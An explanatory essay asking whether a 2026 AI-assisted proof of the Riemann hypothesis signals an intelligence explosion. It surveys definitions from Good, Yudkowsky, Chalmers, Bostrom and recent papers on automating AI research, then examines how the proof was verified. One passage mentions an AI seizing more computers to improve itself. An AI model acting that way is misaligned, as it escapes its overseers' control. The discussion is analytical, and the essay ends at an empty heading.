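# Does machine invention beyond human capacity amount to an intelligence explosion?

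## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps speeding up because each advance speeds the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In November 2026 a mathematical result brought it back into the news. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

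Much of the reaction concerned AI more than number theory. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about advanced AI, who wrote that the methods behind the proof should carry over to any task with a definite test of success, including making AI better at making AI. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argued that AI models can now automate AI research because it is intellectually easier than the Riemann hypothesis. The newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* was more guarded, saying that the proof might foreshadow faster progress in AI but that nobody knows.

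All three go from what a machine did in mathematics to how fast AI will improve. That step is much older than the proof, and its assumptions are easiest to see in Good's paper.

### Good's argument

Good had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, and a large part of it presents a theory of how the brain works, because he thought people would have to understand the brain or human thought better before they could design a machine to surpass it. (He also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's systems.) The argument about the explosion fits into a single paragraph. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

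1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

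In step 3, "even better machines" could mean machines better than the ones people design, or machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. The first reading follows from steps 1 and 2. An intelligence explosion requires the second, which doesn't follow, because a machine could be better at design than every living engineer and still be unable to design a machine better than itself.

It also needs the step to repeat quickly enough. Suppose each machine does design a better one, but every improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains then add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds twice the first gain, however many machines follow. The paragraph uses the word "unquestionably" but gives no argument against this possibility. Most of the modern theory of the subject is about returns to research, and specifically whether improvements get harder to find faster than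 the machines get better at finding them.

Good's comparison with "any man" also leaves a gap, because he measures the machine against one person at a time, while machine design is the work of a whole field. One machine that designs somewhat better than the best living designer adds one excellent designer to thousands of others. It would change the pace of the whole field only if it were enormously better or faster, or if there were a great many copies of it.

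Good's remark about the last invention is also a separate claim, about who does the inventing afterwards. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, which could happen at a steady pace. His proviso about docility concerns the problem of control, which would arise with or without an explosion.

Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had required less of the machine. It need only be "good enough" for people to put it to work on designing a better one, and an explosion will then "clearly occur". It did not have to surpass anyone at chess, poetry or number theory. This argument is simpler, since it depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines. It is not obvious why Good later required so much more, but his view of costs may be part of the reason. In the 1965 paper he supposed that a machine of merely human ability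 would be uneconomical to build, and that an ultraintelligent one might cost only twice as much. On that assumption, there is hardly any period in which machines are useful to research but not yet far above human level, so treating the two thresholds as one makes little difference.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what would happen if such a machine existed.

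### How AI systems get better

To see where machines could enter the process of making better machines, it helps to know roughly what that process is.

The AI systems in question are models, which are very large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a proof. Developers start with more or less random numbers, and a program then adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gets better, first at predicting text and later at tasks that are scored. This process is called training, and for a leading model it takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

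Compute is the computing power used in AI work. Training a model takes a great deal of it. Running the finished model also takes compute, and so does testing ideas, because researchers usually find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses.

Once training ends, the model is a file, and the company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, each on a different task. A second human expert takes as long to educate as the first, while a second copy of a model needs only the compute to run it. This undermines Good's reasoning about costs, since a model of ordinary human ability could be well worth having if the same hardware can run a great many copies. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a laboratory with AI able to replace its human employees fully could multiply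 its workforce by 100,000, and that such a workforce, working on AI research, could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. On their figure, a laboratory of 1,000 people would have the equivalent of 100 million. The figure is for the number of workers, though, and their output would not grow 100,000-fold, because they would share one stock of chips for their experiments.

AI research here means all the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. It includes inventing algorithms, writing the code that keeps thousands of chips busy, preparing data, running experiments and working out why a training run went wrong. Some progress comes from buying more chips. The rest is software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capability from the same compute. If a new method lets a laboratory reach last year's performance with half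 of last year's compute, software efficiency has doubled.

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems help make improved AI systems that are better at making the next improvement. "Self" is a little misleading, since a model is usually pictured as helping to build its successor rather than rewriting itself. If a model finds a cheaper way to answer customers' queries, it has improved AI once. The improvement becomes recursive if the laboratory spends the savings on running more copies of the model as researchers, and those copies find the next saving sooner. Generation time is how long one round takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helped to make.

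### Level and rate

Good's paragraph joins two separate claims. The first, that a machine can invent what no person can, is about level, meaning how capable AI is at a given time. The second, that progress in AI feeds on itself, is about rate, meaning how fast that capability grows. A photograph of a car far down the road shows its position but not whether it is accelerating. Similarly, a machine's ability to invent what no person can does not show whether progress in AI is feeding on itself.

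One of them, the prover, proves hundreds of theorems a year that no human being can prove, and mathematicians spend their careers trying to understand its output. But it contributes nothing to AI research, because its theorems have no bearing on training methods and it cannot write research code or interpret an experiment. The laboratory that built it still needs twelve months to produce each new generation of AI, as it did before the prover existed. The level of AI has risen beyond human ability, at least in mathematics, but the rate of AI progress has not changed.

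The other machine, the crew, is no better than a good human researcher and produces nothing useful when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But it runs in a million copies, all working on AI research. Their first round of improvement takes twelve months. It makes each copy faster and cheaper to run, though no cleverer, so the next round takes nine months and the one after that takes six. An intelligence explosion is under way for as long as the rounds keep getting shorter, even though no machine has yet made a discovery beyond human capacity.

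Whether rounds keep getting shorter matters more than the million copies. Suppose the crew cut the time for a round from twelve months to three, and every later round also took three. AI progress would be four times as fast as before, which would be an enormous event but not an explosion, because no advance would be speeding up the next. If rounds keep getting shorter only because investors keep paying for more chips, progress is speeding up, but earlier advances aren't the cause.

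The two machines show that neither claim entails the other, but the claims could still be related in practice. If the crew's rounds kept getting shorter for long enough, and some of them improved ability as well as cost, its successors would very likely surpass people at mathematics and much else. A discovery beyond human capacity would then be a late effect of the explosion. In Good's account, however, superhuman ability comes first and causes the acceleration.

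Wang's argument implies that nothing like the prover could exist. If AI research is easier than the Riemann hypothesis, a machine that can do the harder thing should manage the easier one. This would hold if intellectual difficulty were a single scale, but machines have not acquired skills in the order in which people find them difficult. Understanding AI raises the possibility of a model that solves the toughest problems in mathematics and struggles to plan a wedding. Business Today quotes Wang as saying that what still separates AI from the best humans everywhere is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", which roughly describes the daily work of AI researchers. His argument may still be right about real systems, but it needs evidence about AI research, which success in mathematics cannot provide, however impressive.

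### Acceleration before superhuman ability

The crew is an extreme case of a point Ajeya Cotra (2023) made about Good's paragraph in *AIs accelerating AI research*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that popular versions of the idea divide history into two phases. In the first, humans do all the AI research, and progress is steady enough to extrapolate. The second begins when they build an artificial superintelligence, a system better than any human at every task. It takes over the research, and years of progress shrink into days or weeks.

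Cotra thought this picture was too all-or-nothing and proposed a gradual one. Researchers delegate whatever work they usefully can to existing models. At first this is a small part of the research, but it makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more and get a larger boost. If this continues for enough rounds without meeting a fundamental obstacle, AI systems end up doing all of the research, and the end state resembles Good's. But a large part of the acceleration may already have happened by then, with the help of models that no one would call superintelligent.

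Her evidence that the process might have started was thin, as she more or less acknowledged. Several researchers she knew were giving simple tasks to the models of early 2023 and felt more productive. One of them put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. This shows that the tool was useful to that person, but it is very weak evidence about the speed of the field. The post is valuable for its reasoning, which does not assume that someone must build a machine above human level before the process can start, and which leaves open how much of the speed-up comes before full automation.

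Cotra argued that if AI is already helping with AI research, milestones should arrive earlier than they would if humans did all the work. Yudkowsky remarked that a week before Alpöge's announcement in November 2026, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. A proof nine years early could mean that AI is speeding up AI research, or only that forecasters overestimated how hard the problem was for a machine while the laboratories moved at the pace everyone had assumed.

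### What a judge has to check

Someone who hears that a machine's discovery amounts to an intelligence explosion therefore has several things to establish, and the order saves work:

1. **What does the speaker mean by "intelligence explosion"?** Some people use the term for very capable AI, or for fast progress. Under those meanings the claim may be true and still say nothing about feedback.
2. **Was the discovery beyond human capacity, and in what sense?** A "no" here removes the claim about level. It does not settle the claim about rate, as the crew shows.
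3. **Did the discovery, or the ability behind it, lead to better AI?** If the system resembles the prover, the inference from the discovery stops at this point. An explosion could still be under way for other reasons.
4. **Does each improvement make the next one come sooner?** A single speed-up, however large, is not enough.
5. **What could hold the process back?** More AI researchers do not automatically bring more chips or quicker experiments.
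6. **Could runaway progress come by another route?** AI that improves across the whole economy might speed up its own development without any dramatic feedback inside a laboratory.
7. **Do measurements show AI progress speeding up, with AI's own contribution as the cause?** The mathematics can say what an explosion would require. Only measurement can say whether one is happening.

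## What counts as an intelligence explosion

People who agree on every fact about the Riemann proof can still disagree about whether it was an intelligence explosion, because they define the term differently. A proof beyond the reach of every mathematician qualifies at once if the term means that machines have begun to think what no person can, but no proof, however deep, can qualify if it means that a year of AI progress now takes a few weeks. The term therefore has to be defined first, and some definitions settle the question on their own.

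### Three ideas under one name

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for at least three ideas about the future of technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted out much of the confusion that year in an essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which gave each idea a modest core claim and a bolder one.

Accelerating change is an idea associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which allow fairly precise predictions of when AI will arrive.

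The event horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Until now, human brains have produced all technology. Once something cleverer exists, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim adds that the future beyond that point is unpredictable, because anyone who could say what a superhuman mind would do would have to be equally clever. (Someone who could always predict a chess computer's next move could play chess as well as the computer does.)

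Yudkowsky kept the name "intelligence explosion" for the idea he shared with Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before hitting physical limits.

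He observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, people can't use a smooth curve to make precise predictions about a period that nobody can predict.

Vinge's event horizon is the closest of the three to invention beyond human capacity. Both depend on whether a machine's thinking has gone beyond what people can follow, not on whether its work helps build the next machine. The imagined prover, which proves theorems no human can prove but contributes nothing to AI research, would put the future of mathematics behind an event horizon because no one could predict what it would prove next. The laboratory that built it would still develop AI at its old pace.

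Vinge combined two ideas, the level of machine intelligence and the rate of progress. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's paragraph and predicts that progress will become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Yudkowsky separated out the idea of level. Anyone who calls a superhuman discovery an intelligence explosion is probably relying on that idea, perhaps without noticing that it leaves out Good's feedback, in which machines design better machines.

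### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the case for an explosion its most careful statement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

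1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line carries the condition "absent defeaters". The timescales are generous, with "before long" meaning roughly within centuries and "soon after" within decades.

The explosion comes from premise 3. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers and proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. It can then build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. After 25 such generations, the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as the original makers, if such numbers make sense for intelligence. This assumes that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

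This thesis supplies the step missing from Good's paragraph, from designing better machines than people do to designing machines better than oneself. Chalmers also listed ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish (as with the halving gains that Good's argument failed to rule out), or design ability might not increase with intelligence at all. A mathematical discovery is relevant to the last possibility, and the prover shows how badly the link between intelligence and design ability could fail.

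Chalmers avoided the trouble with the word "intelligence" by restating the argument for any capacity, G, that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If people can start that process, G will rise, and so will any capacities that correlate with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for G. Theorem-proving is at best one of the correlated capacities, and a jump in it is weak evidence that G has risen, because developers can train a machine for mathematics directly.

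Chalmers used "defeaters" to mean whatever stops intelligent systems from using their design ability. His examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a similar case in September 2026, after OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models. An explosion that is technically possible may not happen because people decide against it.

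AI++ is a level of intelligence, however, and nothing in the four lines requires each generation to arrive sooner than the last. Chalmers treated a "speed explosion" as a logically separate idea. Suppose a machine takes two years to build a successor that works twice as fast, and each successor does the same. The second machine then needs one year, the third needs six months, and the endless series is over within four years. He thought intelligence and speed explosions would work well together, but either could happen alone.

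### Effort against difficulty

Nick Bostrom put speed at the centre. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by how skilful it is. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response. If the effort doubles while further improvement becomes twice as hard, the system keeps improving at the same speed. Bostrom expected the effort to grow sharply after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises.

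A discovery could matter to this ratio in two ways. If the system that made the discovery is also a good AI researcher, the system adds to the effort. If the discovery reveals an easier way to improve AI, it lowers the recalcitrance. A correct Riemann proof does not necessarily do either. Even a discovery that halved recalcitrance would double the speed of progress only once, unless the faster progress led to another such discovery.

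The ratio is less useful for forecasting, because nobody has an independent measure of recalcitrance. People infer it from how much progress a given effort produced, so they learn it only afterwards.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), published a year before Bostrom's book, included a similar idea in its definition. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises that definition as saying that an intelligence explosion occurs when putting cognitive resources into improving cognition accelerates the returns from doing so. A related version, common among AI safety researchers, requires returns that are fast and consistent over an extended period. It doesn't require the machine to work on its own code. The machine might instead seize more computers, or work out how proteins fold and use that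 knowledge to build microscopic computers to run on.

That last route starts with a scientific discovery, so under this definition a discovery could be part of an explosion. But it would count because of the computers it led to, and a single return would not be sustained. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, a large part of the folding problem, but no microscopic computers followed.

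### Automation and speed

Recent definitions are more concrete because they were written with real laboratories in mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation without people. Its example is an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Together, the copies would do the work of a million people, but the paper discusses an overall speed-up of only tenfold, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Under its definition, the recursion becomes an explosion only if new generations come fast enough and the gains do not quickly level off.

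The third author is the same Alexandr Wang who argued in November 2026 that models able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can automate AI research. If he is right, he has shown that a recursion is feasible. Under the distinction in his earlier paper, that leaves open whether the recursion would lead to an intelligence explosion.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 28 September 2026) is the most prominent recent statement on the subject. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, all writing in a personal capacity.

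"Years" here means years of progress at some reference pace, as Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, a Spanish-language summary, makes clear. The phrase can describe very different speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months would be roughly a doubling, and ten years in one month would be a 120-fold increase. The paper's modelling gives a better idea of the scale. In some of the models, progress becomes ten times faster within 18 months of full automation, so that a year's advance takes about five weeks, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), from Brazil, adds the condition that nothing gets in the way.

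Chan and colleagues treat automating AI research and speeding it up as separate things. They cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. That share could reach 100% while progress continued at the old speed, because more research labour need not bring proportionately more progress. Frictions such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate could limit the gains. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome these frictions, but they don't assume it. They also want companies to report the extent of automation and the pace of progress separately, which would make little sense if automation guaranteed faster progress.

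Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the authors as saying that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, but the published summary uses "could". Olson adds later in the article that they regard an explosion as far from certain. Exame reports that they think it has not yet begun, but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. According to Diario TI, the paper describes its own evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

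A single tenfold speed-up that then levelled off would meet a threshold of this kind, even though no advance would be speeding up the next. The mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe does involve feedback, because better systems add to the research workforce, but someone who measured only the pace could not tell a continuing explosion from a one-off speed-up.

Other definitions change the threshold or what it applies to. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* requires a feedback loop of AI creating better AI to make AI progress "very fast", but gives no figure. It allows loops through chips and industry as well as software. In a 2023 survey, the AI Impacts project asked machine learning researchers about technological progress in general. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, the question was whether feedback could make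 such progress more than ten times faster in under five years, with AI automating most research and development, and 53% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more. Because this definition covers all technology, an AI that made thousands of discoveries in medicine and materials might satisfy it without improving AI at all, provided the feedback loop had led to those discoveries.

### What AI researchers have in mind

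Interviews by Field and colleagues give some idea of how researchers use the term "intelligence explosion". They invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations. They found seven of the participants through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and referrals.

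This method is good for collecting reasons but poor for counting opinions, because most of the people invited did not take part, and those who did had often already worked on the subject. The first author also did the main thematic coding without a second reader to check it.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. So at least some of these researchers accepted that AI will help to build better AI but doubted that the process would explode. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish recursion from explosion.

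Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One company researcher put the difference down to having watched earlier objections turn out to be false. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. There was also a selection effect, since believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Company researchers therefore have the best view of the evidence but also the strongest incentive to find it impressive, and I don't see how 25 interviews could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the incentive.

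The definition that participants heard makes their answers harder to interpret. The study's list of terms defines an intelligence explosion as a process in which each generation of AI develops the next "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth, until the process needs no human help. The definition given with the interview question instead refers to "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension".

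These wordings are not equivalent, and a sceptic might easily accept the first and reject the second. Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage each year, which doesn't require feedback from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues show that the compute used to create AI models has grown exponentially for decades, mostly while AI contributed nothing to AI research. The phrase "beyond our comprehension" recalls Vinge's horizon. One company scientist in the study made the same combination, defending the word "singularity" because they saw it as "an event horizon" and couldn't picture having built something that improved itself so quickly.

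### The definitions compared

| Definition | What someone would have to observe | Would one discovery satisfy it? | Would a steady stream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology in general changing faster and faster | No | Only if the stream itself kept speeding up |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds beyond human ability, whose actions people can't predict | Nearly, if the ability behind it were general | Yes, if it covered most fields |
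| Chain reaction (Yudkowsky, 2007) | Each gain in intelligence triggering more than one further gain | No | Only if the discoveries improved intelligence |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | A machine as far above the ablest person as that person is above a mouse | No | It would be evidence, if it covered nearly everything |
| Optimisation power over recalcitrance (Bostrom) | Design effort outgrowing difficulty, with the system supplying most of the effort | No | Only if the discoveries added effort or reduced difficulty |
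| Sustained returns on cognitive investment | Fast, repeated gains in cognitive ability over a long period | No, though it could be the first link | Yes, if each discovery added ability that helped to find the next |
| Intelligence recursion (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AI systems doing all AI research without people; for an explosion, fast rounds that don't level off | No | No, unless the stream consisted of successive AI systems |
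| Tenfold technological progress (AI Impacts survey) | Technology advancing over ten times faster within five years, through feedback from automated research | No | Yes, if the stream were large enough and feedback produced it |
| Years into months (Chan and colleagues) | Years of AI progress, at a reference pace, arriving in months or less | No | Only if the discoveries sped up AI |
| Interview definition (Field and colleagues) | Each generation of AI building the next faster and better, in the end without people | No | Only if each discovery produced a better builder of AI |

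The event horizon is the only definition in the table that a single discovery comes close to meeting, and the only one that doesn't require anything to improve after the first superhuman mind appears. Someone who answers yes on that basis is making a claim about how capable AI is, which gives no reason to expect a particular change in how fast it improves.

### The best case for answering yes

A better argument for yes does not depend on a lenient definition. A machine that out-invents humans in every field also out-invents them in AI design. It will therefore build better AI than people could, and that AI will out-invent it in turn. This is Good's argument with invention in place of intelligence, and its first half is sound. If a machine surpassed people at every kind of invention, it would be unreasonable to expect AI research to continue as before.

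The first problem is the word "every". A proof in number theory is evidence about a system's ability in mathematics, and it would also be evidence about AI design if the system's abilities were general. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues, a start-up founder, described current models as "spiky", strong in some domains and much weaker in others. On this view, a model can get stuck wherever it lacks competence, so the sign to look for is more even performance across domains rather than another record in mathematics.

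Mathematics also has the advantage, which other fields only partly share, that Lean can easily pick out the correct proofs from a thousand machine-generated attempts. Two participants thought this kind of sorting was the hard part of automating research, rather than the supply of ideas. A doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which research idea will prove important.

Still, much AI research has a clear test of success. A new training method is better if it reaches the same performance with less compute, and a professor in the study pictured automated research as a gigantic search through choices of this sort. Yudkowsky claims that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to tasks with such a test. His claim is fairly persuasive for this part of AI research, but much less so for deciding which problem a company should use its chips on for the next month.

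Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the methods that train models on human feedback, holds one of the more confident views. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expect much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research "the way it already has maths". Even on this view, mathematics has already been automated, but the acceleration is still to come and depends on automating AI research. Mathematics is a reasonable precedent, but AI research may not follow it.

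Besides generality, an intelligence explosion requires that AI design remain improvable at a sustained pace. Suppose a machine out-invents everyone at designing AI, and in its first year finds everything that human researchers would have found in the next ten. Its successor is much more capable, but the easy improvements are gone, so it also makes ten years' worth of progress in a year, as does the system after that. AI progress is now ten times faster than it was under people, and a machine beyond human capacity designs every new system, but each gain in capability only just offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If improvements got harder any faster, progress would slow down even with superhuman inventors at work.

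No discovery in mathematics can show how quickly improvements to AI get harder to find. A discovery in AI design would be slightly more informative, since it would show that at least one improvement had remained to be found. Checking whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter requires comparing at least two rounds, which takes three successive generations of AI. With only two rounds, the difference could easily be luck.

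## How to tell whether a discovery was beyond human capacity

The phrase "beyond human capacity" has at least four meanings, and a discovery can satisfy one of them without coming near the others:

1. No human had done it. This is a claim about who came first. The evidence is a search of the literature, plus the word of people who work on the problem. Every new theorem passes, including the ones in doctoral theses.
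2. No human could have done it in the time, or at the scale. The evidence is a record of what the machine did and how long it took, set against the speed at which people do similar work. A pocket calculator passes.
3. No human can yet follow it. Experts must have tried to follow the result and failed. The claim also needs a date, because they may succeed next month.
4. No human could ever do it. This requires a reason why every person must fail, with any amount of time and training.

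A clear example of the second meaning comes from August 2026, when Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that the run took eleven days and that people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. A human-led project with a similar aim had started in 2024 with funding for five years. Only the pace was beyond people, since Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

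Excited headlines suggest the fourth meaning, but almost nobody ever has evidence for it. A long history of failed attempts isn't enough, since most famous theorems had one before somebody proved them. A formal proof makes the claim even harder to defend, because it is a finite list of steps, each simple enough for a person to check, and a patient enough person could in principle work through them all. Only length could make that impossible, and someone would have to show that every possible proof is too long to work through in a human lifetime. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel found that some short statements have only extremely long proofs within a given set of axioms. But logicians construct such statements for this purpose, and stronger axioms can make the proofs short. Nobody knows how to show anything similar for an ordinary problem in number theory.

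Someone judging a real case can first check whether the result is correct and whether it is what people take it to be. If it fails either check, the claim that it was beyond human capacity usually fails too. If it passes both, the harder questions are how much people contributed and whether they would have reached the result without the machine.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. The logarithmic integral, a smooth formula for estimating how many primes there are, gives about 78,627 up to a million, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts to, which for a million is 1,000.

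Riemann arrived at his hypothesis through the zeta function, which takes a number s and returns the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to inputs for which that sum makes no sense. The inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of the square root of −1). Some inputs make the output zero, and each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x. A zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave that grows like the square root of x. A zero with real part 0.8 would add one that grows much faster, like x^0.8. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part exactly 1/2, apart from a harmless set at the negative even numbers.

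### Whether the proof is correct

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for human referees. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the grounds on which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics in Lean.) They applied four criteria:

1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
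2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker accepted it, as did several others that outside programmers had written in different languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

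The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another's work is less circular than it may sound. Only a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether a step is valid, and programmers have written separate versions of it that are unlikely to share a bug. The kernel also applies fixed rules literally, whereas an AI model like Claude is statistical.

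James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain of the proof while others were still checking the code, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He cautioned that people must make sure Lean has verified what they wanted it to verify. The first and third criteria address that worry, so this result is about as certain as new mathematics gets.

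Official recognition will take longer. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains that the institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could have the prize.

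There is little point in asking whether a discovery was beyond human capacity until people know whether it is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof produced by around 10,000 AI agents that would, if correct, settle the Millennium problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Almost a month later, mathematicians were still trying to work out whether the proof was correct and whether it added anything to human understanding, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*.

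### Whether it is the result people took it for

The certificate of 21 November covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a family of related functions, and expected his method to reach further with more time. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that two shorter versions of the code, which appeared on 25 November, also prove the generalised hypothesis and have passed independent checks. On 29 November an organisation called Axiom Math announced a further extension to functions that belong to certain other number systems. This proof is less secure because its code, though it builds, takes three outside results as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems.

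People can also easily confuse a result with a more famous related one. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper by an unreleased version of Claude about the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros have real part 1/2, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Howlett, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, explains why this was not two-thirds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There are infinitely many zeros, so even a figure of 100% would allow exceptions, as long as they were a vanishingly small share of the total. Maynard called the work "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution" but saw no way for any such approach to prove the hypothesis. The full proof arrived three months later, but his remark was about the kind of approach used in August.

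Striking numbers also need checking. Mint reported that Alpöge's work with Claude had produced over 250,000 pages, and people took this as the length of a written-out proof. On 23 November Alpöge said that the figure was a joke and that he hadn't expected anyone to take it literally. He was not joking about the code, which he described as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still presented the page count as fact in December, but a figure meant as a joke is not evidence that the proof is beyond human comprehension.

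### How much people contributed

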